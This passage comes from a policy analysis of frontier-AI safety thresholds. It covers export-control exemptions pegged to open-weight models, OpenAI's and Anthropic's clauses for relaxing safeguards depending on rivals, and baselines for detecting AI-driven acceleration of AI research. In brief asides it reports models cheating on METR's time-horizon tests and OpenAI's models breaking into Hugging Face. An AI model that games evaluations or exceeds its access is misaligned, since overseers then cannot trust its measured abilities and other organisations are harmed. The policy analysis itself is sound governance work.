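| Researchers publish a method that is three times as efficient | still 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | no |
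| A French company publishes a stronger model still | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | no |

Note 2 does not limit the comparison to American models, so one release in China could have lifted an American control. The control would have been lifted for every destination, because an exempt model is no longer in the category, though other export rules might still have applied. How soon this would have happened depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which researchers dispute.

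The Chinese release in the table would also have loosened the rules for companies that build on published models. These companies could do a limited amount of further training without putting the result under control. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the number in Note 2, whichever was higher. After the release, the limit would have tripled to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Note 2 does not always exempt the models that the bureau said it would. Suppose a developer publishes a model that it trained efficiently, with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, along with its methods. An American company has a weaker closed model that it trained less efficiently, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. According to the bureau's explanation, the closed model would be exempt because it is weaker. Note 2 would not exempt it, because the company used more operations than a developer would now need to match the published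 model.

The opposite can happen if the developer publishes the weights but keeps its methods secret. Suppose matching its model with published methods would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and a closed laboratory with better secret methods uses 3 × 10²⁶ to train a far more capable model. Note 2 exempts that model, although attackers would have a strong incentive to steal it. The bureau knew such methods existed, since it gave them as one reason closed models were ahead of open ones.

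The exemption would also have depended on the choice of benchmarks, which Note 2 does not name. A general index could have exempted a model that trailed the best open model overall but was much better at biology, like Model B in the earlier example. The rule relied on the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy to compare models. An exporter could classify its own model using their published opinions or the bureau's guidance, or it could ask the bureau to decide. The exemption had no margin, so a small error in the estimate could have determined whether a company needed a licence.

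*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the rule left most open-source development outside export controls. An American company that wanted to send its weights to a Brazilian firm would probably have been refused, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without permission. The bureau reasoned that open models help small companies and safety researchers. That may justify letting people publish today's open models, but it has little bearing on a future one that is dangerous. If such a model had been released, the exemption would have removed controls from other models.

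None of this was tested in practice, because in May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. In April 2025 it added a way to relax these requirements. OpenAI said it "may adjust" them if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

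The clause set four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

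The wording may change. In August 2026, after its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). In May, OpenAI (2026) had still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The requirements that the clause can relax were also vague already. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version committed OpenAI to little and that the company had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. An outsider would have trouble proving that OpenAI had relaxed a requirement if nobody could say how strict it had been.

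### Anthropic's significant lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The policy it adopted in February 2026 made its promise to delay depend on its competitors. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, applies that promise to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

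If Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy does not define "significant" in months or points.

A separate commitment applies when Anthropic has no lead but all the competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic then has to match or exceed their overall safeguards, and must delay if it can't. This duty lapses if even one of those competitors falls short. If each of five competitors had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, independently of the others, the chance that all five would meet it is about 33 per cent.

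Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another of the company's reasons. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

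The new clause gives Anthropic an incentive to understate its lead, because it can go ahead if it concludes that it has no significant lead. But customers and investors want to hear that its models are the best. An independent estimate would make it harder for the company to claim a large lead to them and a small one to its safety reviewers.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, takes significant responsibility for the move away from hard commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He fairly points out that the text of earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

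The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses treat weak evidence very differently.

| | OpenAI's clause (April 2025) | Anthropic's clause (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What loosens it | a rival's release without comparable safeguards | the loss of a significant lead |
| What the company may then do | require weaker safeguards | stop delaying its model |
| Do rivals' unreleased models count? | no | yes, if a rival will soon have one |
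| If the evidence about rivals is unclear | the requirements stay | no duty to delay |

Suppose the best estimate of Anthropic's lead is eight months, but it could be anywhere from two to fourteen. A rival two months behind will "soon" have its own model, so Anthropic may lack clear evidence of a lead and have no duty to delay. OpenAI would need to confirm that the rival had released a model with weak safeguards before loosening anything. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

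The policy contains some checks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with them and explain how the comparison affected its decision. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its mission, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. This partly addresses the problem of the five suppliers, because the public would at least learn of the risk. The company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

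### How two clauses can lower each other

Suppose Company X has a clause like OpenAI's and Company Y has one like Anthropic's. An expert scores their safeguards from 0 to 100. Y has also promised to keep its score at 60 or more whatever its rivals do, much as Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

| Step | What happens | X's safeguards | Y's safeguards |
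|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Y is in the lead and delays its new model until its safeguards reach 90 | 80 | 90 required |
| 1 | X releases an equally capable model, so Y no longer has to wait and releases its own | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | X confirms that Y's safeguards are weaker and lowers its own, but stays above Y | 72 | 70 |
| 3 | Y decides that a new model with weaker safeguards adds little to the risk X already poses | 72 | 62 |
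| 4 | X lowers its safeguards again | 64 | 62 |

Neither company has broken its promise. X has always stayed above Y, and Y has never gone below 60. But both are now close to Y's unconditional minimum, which neither considered adequate at the start. Each step was also small enough that the company taking it could argue it had not meaningfully increased overall risk.

If both companies had X's clause and measured each other perfectly, this could not happen. Each would have to stay above the other, so the weaker one would have no grounds to go lower. But a company knows its own safeguards in detail and sees only some of its rival's. Suppose both start at 80, each underestimates the other by 10 points, and each is willing to drop to 2 points above its estimate of the other. X thinks Y is at 70 and drops to 72. Y thinks X is at 62 and drops to 64. X then thinks Y is at 54 and drops to 56. A trusted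 outside estimate that put both companies at 80 would have prevented the first drop.

Similar clauses can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

These clauses allow a company to loosen its safeguards but don't require it to, and companies sometimes accept delays that their rivals don't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to meet its own safety standards. OpenAI has acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, now want common standards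 so that careful developers don't fall behind. If every serious competitor followed the same standard, a clause about careless rivals would rarely apply. Until then, a company that loses ground by pausing will be more tempted to use the clause.

### The supercomputer limits

The American government had already tried adjusting export limits to the computers that were available. During the 1990s it restricted sales of powerful computers that other countries might use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers became faster, a limit that had once covered only supercomputers began to cover common commercial machines.

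In a 1995 study for Stanford University, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart estimated which computers the government could still hope to control. The study was a key factor in the decision to relax the limits in January 1996. The new limits varied by destination. For "tier three" countries, which included India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones.

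Two years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the study's evidence. The study had concluded that certain computers were uncontrollable because they were available worldwide and the government lacked the resources to control them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for either reason. The study also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. A companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), added that the government had relaxed the limits before finding out how these countries might use such machines for military purposes.

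GAO also found that few foreign manufacturers competed with American ones, and American companies reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier three countries. Russia, China and India had built their own machines, but GAO believed these had limited capabilities. Its testimony to Congress suggested that tier three countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. If so, the civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was 3.5 times the level that foreign availability justified.

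GAO's evidence also had a weakness. Once American companies could sell a computer without a licence, they had little reason to lose the sale to a foreign competitor, so the absence of lost sales doesn't show that foreign companies couldn't have supplied one. GAO also found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion, which doesn't show that the conclusion was false. The Stanford researchers responded to the criticism, and GAO's reply is in the record of a Senate hearing on the dispute (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-871*).

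The civilian limit for tier three countries rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. A follow-up study from the same Stanford centre, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), provided much of the basis for the 1999 changes. By then the law required the President to report on the military uses of computers at the new levels and their effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) agreed that computers were getting more powerful, but found that the President's report implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported. American companies and their foreign partners still dominated the market for most of these machines.

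That finding shows a circularity in the availability argument. When one country's companies supply most of the market, what foreigners can buy depends mainly on what that country allows. Raising the limit makes the machines more available, and officials can then cite that availability to justify raising it again. The same could happen with open-weight AI models if the leading publisher were American, though a Chinese release would be real evidence of foreign supply.

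A later rise in the limit relied on the government's forecast that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would become widely available. GAO found that this had "not materialized", and that only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a machine, IT World Canada reported. GAO called the decision to raise the limit "analytically weak", partly because the information from the computer industry was inadequate. The companies that supplied that information also stood to sell more computers if the limit went up.

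Officials had reason to rely on forecasts, because changing a limit takes time. If computers double in speed every 18 months and a new limit takes two years to introduce, a limit based on today's machines will be too low by a factor of about 2.5 when it takes effect. But a limit that is too low for a year loses some sales, while one that is too high can let through machines that nobody can take back.

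The AI Diffusion rule counted only models that were already published, so it didn't require forecasts. Anthropic's clause requires the company to predict what its competitors will "soon develop".

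## Thresholds set against the past pace of progress

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, and one way a model can qualify is by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Applying that test requires knowing how fast AI was progressing before. The baseline is therefore a rate of progress, such as 8 ECI points a year, rather than a level of capability, such as 167 points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds, and all three companies want to detect the start of recursive self-improvement.

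### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's threshold, introduced in October 2024, covered models that could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new method needs half as many operations to reach the same result, a model trained with it on the same chips has twice the effective compute.

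The detailed definition, which Anthropic kept in its March 2025 update, compares this growth with a reference period. A model would cross the threshold if the effective compute of the world's best model grew as much in one year as it would have in two years at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that average as

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold a year

where 4.2 is the yearly growth in training compute, 2.8 the gain from more efficient algorithms and 3 the gain from refinements after the main training run. Two years at that pace come to 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

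The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold.

By the same numbers, AI could double researchers' output without doubling the pace of progress. Suppose AI doubles the pace of both algorithmic improvements and later refinements, while companies keep adding chips at the usual rate. Growth for the year is then 4.2 × 2.8² × 3², or about 296-fold, which would have taken 1.6 years at the old pace. To fit two years of progress into one, AI would have to make both kinds of improvement come about 2.7 times as fast.

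The February 2026 policy still referred to 2018–2024, and some readers thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. The revised text also replaced the fixed years with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D" (research and development).

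The July 2026 version adds a second comparison. Progress must be twice as fast as the expected rate and also twice as fast as the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions, sustained over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects or one it has observed.

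The second comparison makes a difference if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose the frontier used to rise 15 points a year without AI's help. Chips then become scarce, and human researchers alone would manage only 7 points a year, but AI assistance keeps the pace at 15. The threshold is crossed under the April wording, because 15 is more than twice 7, but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before.

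Anthropic defends this result by arguing that a steady trend may well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect the onset of dramatic self-improvement. That defense is reasonable for this purpose, but in the example more than half of the progress depends on AI, and people may be checking less and less of the research. A model can also count as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost, but this test would detect the problem only at a late stage.

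### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Google DeepMind's "historical rates"

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and hacking. In its first framework, from December 2023, the highest level for autonomy included a model that could conduct AI research entirely on its own. That framework did not refer to the pace of progress. The April 2025 framework introduced a baseline. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

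*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes two alternative tests for the "Critical" level. One is a superhuman AI research scientist. The other is a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks.

If four weeks is a fifth of the time the step originally took, the original took about 20 weeks. That is roughly the time between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later. Measured between those dates, the same fivefold speedup would shorten the step to less than three weeks.

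The critique's main objection is that nobody can measure this threshold, because OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". The requirement that the speed-up last also delays any finding that the threshold has been crossed. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, waiting three months to be sure would allow as much progress as 15 months did in 2024.

Its proposed alternative is to halt development when METR's 50 per cent time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This threshold is fixed, so nobody would have to estimate the past pace of progress, but the time horizon is still difficult to measure. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Since 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, the higher estimate would put the model close to the limit and the lower one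 far below it.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave the example of a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The company's September 2025 framework refers instead to AI progress that has accelerated substantially from historical rates. It doesn't specify which historical period to compare against or how large the speedup must be, so two careful assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

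| Threshold | What has to speed up | Compared with | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | effective compute of the best model | average of early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | overall capabilities | the rate expected without significant AI help | 2 times |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | overall capabilities | the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without such help | 2 times |
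| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | a generational improvement | equivalent progress in 2024 | 5 times |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress | historical rates | "substantially" |

### How the reference period decides the answer

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The earlier pace was therefore about 8 points a year (15 / 1.9). The best score rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), a gain of 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year.

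| Reference period | Pace in that period | Recent pace of 16 points, as a multiple | Pace that would count as a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 points a year | about 2 | 16 points a year |
| After April 2024 | 15 points a year | 1.07 | 30 points a year |

The pace of progress has just about doubled compared with the earlier baseline but has hardly changed compared with the later one. Even against the earlier baseline, it is unclear whether it has doubled, because a 2-point error in Astra's score would put the recent pace anywhere from 14 to 18 points a year.

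OpenAI's choice of 2024 as the reference year has the same problem, because the pace changed during that year. Five times the 2024 pace is about 40 points a year based on early 2024 and 75 based on late 2024.

Anthropic's current wording uses the fastest sustained rate, but this doesn't fully avoid the problem. Only periods without significant AI contributions count, and the policy doesn't specify when contributions became significant. Someone who thinks AI was already helping significantly by spring 2024 would have to use the older pace of 8 points a year, and could conclude that progress has already doubled. Someone who dates this to 2026 could use 15, and would then wait for 30.

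METR's time horizons give a similar result. They doubled every 207 days for models released from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days for models released since 2024. If METR finds next year that they are doubling every 100 days, progress will be more than twice as fast as the 2019–2025 rate but slower than the rate since 2024. To be twice as fast as the rate since 2024, horizons would have to double every 44 or 45 days, or grow about 300-fold in a year.

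The two measures don't fully agree with each other either. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 8 points a year implies a doubling every 228 days, and 15 points a year implies one every 122 days. The older rate is fairly close to METR's 207 days, but the newer one is much slower than the recent pace METR measured.

Drafters also have to specify the unit for measuring progress. If time horizons rise from one hour to two, four and eight at regular intervals, their growth rate is constant, but the number of hours gained doubles each time. An official who counted hours gained would find that progress was always accelerating. Anthropic avoids this problem by defining double the pace as two ordinary years of progress in one year. If time horizons grow ninefold in an ordinary year, they grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

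Stretching the top of the ECI's scale, which would leave its predictions unchanged, would also make recent progress look faster.

### Separating acceleration from its cause

Progress can speed up because companies buy more chips, hire more researchers, discover a better training method or use AI to do research. Only the last suggests that AI is starting to improve itself. The acceleration in 2024 probably had other causes. It came around the time developers began training models to reason step by step, when AI agents could still do little research on their own.

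Assigning shares to the causes is hard because they interact. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 10 points a year. Adding either more chips or AI researchers alone would raise the pace to 12. Adding both would raise it to 20, because the AI researchers could design more experiments and the laboratory would have enough chips to run them. Removing either one would then lower the pace by 8 points. Each therefore seems responsible for 8 of the 10 extra points, so there is no single answer to what share is due to AI.

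Anthropic requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be "plausible". This standard is sensible because nobody can rerun the same year without AI, so a stricter requirement might never be met, however fast progress became.

The amount of work AI does is easier to measure than its effect on the pace of progress. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). If an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a human's, the agents add 31 per cent to the organisation's labour, and if it is worth the same, they make the total 4.1 times as large. Even then, progress would not become 4.1 times as fast if researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

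Direct comparisons between AI and human researchers help a little. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes an Anthropic experiment on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar period of five to seven days. This is good evidence that AI can do some open-ended research, but an experiment with one problem and two people can't show how much faster a whole company is progressing.

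Safety measures can also hide an acceleration. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If AI doubles a company's pace from 15 points a year to 30, but the company stops all work on capabilities for six weeks, it gains about 26.5 points that year. That is about 1.8 times the baseline, below a threshold set at double the pace, but AI will still double the company's pace when work resumes. An estimator could correct for this by also reporting the pace without the pauses.

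### How Anthropic judges its own models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, with each major model. In 2026, it began using the slope of a capability index in these reports to check whether progress was accelerating. The basic method is to fit one line to older models' scores and another to recent models' scores, then compare the slopes.

The result depends on where the first line ends. Suppose the best models score 120, 124, 128, 136, 144 and 152 at six-month intervals.

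| Where the analyst divides the data | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 8 points a year | 16 points a year | 2.0 |
| After 18 months | 10.7 points a year | 16 points a year | 1.5 |
| After 24 months | 12 points a year | 16 points a year | 1.3 |

The pace doubled after the first year, but an analyst who dates the change later includes some of the faster progress in the baseline and finds a smaller increase. Fixing the dividing date before seeing the new scores would stop a company from choosing whichever date suits it best.

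According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models have set a new, higher trendline. Anthropic still concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research. It attributed the improvement mainly to advances its staff believed they had made without much help from AI. It also relied on staff members' experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them.

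Staff who use a model every day know things about it that benchmarks miss, but they may misjudge how much it helps them, and they work for the company that makes it. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar difficulty with an earlier threshold, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

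The slope also shows AI's effect on research only after a delay. If a model starts speeding up research in January and the resulting improvements go into a successor that appears in September, the index won't show the acceleration until then. Staff surveys and records of what AI agents do could provide earlier but less objective evidence.

Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's assessment. IFP notes that as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding, because one company's progress can speed up while the industry's pace stays the same. For example, if the frontier rises 15 points in a year, a company that starts the year 10 points behind and ends it level with the frontier gains 25 points.

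The cause of the improvement is much harder to check from outside. An outsider would need to know which discoveries went into the new model, how much each contributed, and what AI did to help. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model the company has already judged highly capable and the report leaves out important information. Anthropic could therefore conclude that a model falls short of that level without triggering a review, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one.

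### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

Amodei argues that AI is already speeding up its own development. In his November essay, which The National quotes, he wrote that "now everything is happening faster". The strongest evidence for this is METR's reported finding that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. That would put the company close to the threshold under the April wording. Under the July wording, progress would also have to be twice as fast as the fastest earlier rate.

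Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He thinks the rate of progress has not kept climbing, although it should if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The ECI's recent pace of 16 points a year is almost the same as the 15 that Epoch AI measured after April 2024, which supports his view.

These claims are compatible, because Amodei's is about how fast progress would be without AI, while Naam's is about whether the observed pace is rising. If human researchers are finding it harder to make new discoveries, AI could be contributing more each year while the overall pace stays the same. A flat trend is still evidence against the claim that a runaway acceleration has begun.

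Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is not yet self-sustaining. A simple calculation shows how this could be true even if AI has already doubled the pace. Suppose human researchers produce 10 points of improvement. The better models then speed up research enough to produce another 5 points, which lead to a further 2.5, and so on. If each round produces a fraction r of the one before, the total is

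10 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the total is 20 points, twice what people would have achieved alone, but each round adds less than the last and the process fades out. When r is 0.9, the total is 100 points. When r is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, so the formula no longer applies.

In this simplified model, a company could cross a threshold set at double the pace while r was still well below 1. This may be a good place for an early warning, because r could rise as AI gets better at research. But a doubling alone would not prove runaway self-improvement. Anthropic tries to distinguish the two by also requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

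OpenAI's position falls between the two. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". But Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement.

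Full automation might not cause a dramatic acceleration either. IFP cites a METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, but says this might only keep progress on its current trend. Companies could run short of useful data. Models might also get much better at mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, without improving as much at work that is harder to grade.

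### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. IFP thought "pace" too vague and proposed a more specific meaning. Experts would first identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as making existing AI more widely available or researching safety and society's defences.

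IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies triggering such a plan yet. It wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance, with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside testers. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how companies could shift resources without going out of business. IFP emphasises that progress could still be much faster than today. It mainly wants to prevent jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking from happening every week or every day.

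OpenAI has proposed something similar at the international level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company wants countries to share measures of progress towards self-improvement and adopt oversight rules that trigger an immediate review. Governments would decide whether to make these standards law, and OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system.

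The best argument for agreeing on thresholds early is that people with different forecasts can accept the same rule. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate sharply gets a commitment to act, and someone who expects it to continue as before doesn't expect the commitment to take effect. But this works only if they also agree on the baseline. A sceptic who accepts a rule triggered by a doubling of the pace might discover that the official estimator uses the years before April 2024 as the baseline, and that progress has already crossed the threshold.

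Thresholds for human oversight would avoid that problem, because nobody would need to know how fast AI progressed in 2023 or what would have happened without AI. A rule could require a review when people check fewer than, say, one in ten of the experiments that AI designs. Such a rule would also address a loss of oversight that happens while progress is steady, which Anthropic's July wording can miss. However, people can approve experiments without understanding them, so a company could meet the requirement without real oversight.

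For either kind of threshold, outsiders would need information that companies mostly keep private. IFP asks companies to publish how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, and how much of their progress comes from more computing power, better algorithms or better data. It would keep these disclosures voluntary and reserve legal requirements for matters such as risk management and serious incidents. A company approaching the threshold could therefore decline to publish the figures showing how close it was.

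## Who could make the estimate

An estimator needs skill, access to companies' private figures, unconditional funding, staff who can report unwelcome results without losing their jobs, and methods that others can repeat. No existing or proposed candidate has all of these.

| Candidate | What it can see | Who pays | Who can dismiss its staff or end its access | Can others repeat its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
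| Developers | everything about their own models, little about rivals' | themselves | their own managers | rarely |
| Epoch AI | mostly released models | donors and clients, including AI companies | its own management; companies control access to unreleased models | mostly |
| METR | released models, and some internal ones by agreement | donors | its own management; companies control access to internal models | partly |
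| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | some unreleased models, by agreement | taxpayers | their governments; companies can refuse access | only if they publish their methods |
| EU scientific panel | what the European Commission obtains for it | the EU | the Commission | only if the Commission publishes enough |
| Proposed industry body | models up to 30 days before release | mostly AI companies | probably its board | not if its tests are private |

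Access and repeatability often conflict. The more an estimate relies on unreleased models and secret tests, the fewer people can check it.

### Developers and non-profits

Only developers can examine unreleased models, training data and compute whenever they like. But each developer sees only its own, so it can't tell how far its models are ahead of a rival's unreleased ones.

Outsiders also have trouble checking developers' assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions in Anthropic's survey of how its staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests and monitoring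 for signs of acceleration.

Employees who doubt their company's figures also risk their jobs by raising those doubts outside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

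METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. For a report on risks in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. This is promising for estimating a baseline because one organisation examined four companies' internal models at about the same time, but any of the four could refuse to take part next time.

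Epoch AI mostly measures released models and publishes its scores, so anyone can recompute its index. Its main difficulty has been with money.

### The FrontierMath dispute

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, in a revised version of its paper. That same day, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models.

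The dispute began in January 2025, when a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. It also said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch AI admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

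It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access agreements before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly. It also arranged to keep the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, this would suggest that OpenAI had trained on them. But this check could detect only a large difference, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would typically score anywhere from 19 to 31 per cent on a set of 50 by chance.

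In April 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 and got about 10 per cent. The difference shows why an estimator should run its own tests, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power and on a different selection of problems. The contract was a problem even if OpenAI kept its promise, because for several weeks readers could not take the funding into account when they judged the benchmark.

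### Governments and the EU panel

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, but governments can underfund them or remove their leaders. The US institute, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The centre has since stopped publishing its research, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

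The American and British institutes rely on companies' cooperation to test models before release. The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code.

The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. They advise the Commission on which models pose systemic risk and help develop benchmarks, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out its evaluations. The panel would therefore be a natural choice to decide which models count as "the most advanced". But it can't demand information from a company directly and has to ask the Commission to do so. Its members serve renewable two-year terms and most have other jobs, which makes them better suited to reviewing an estimate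 than to testing every new model. The Commission's powers also don't cover models that companies use only for research.

### What public models miss

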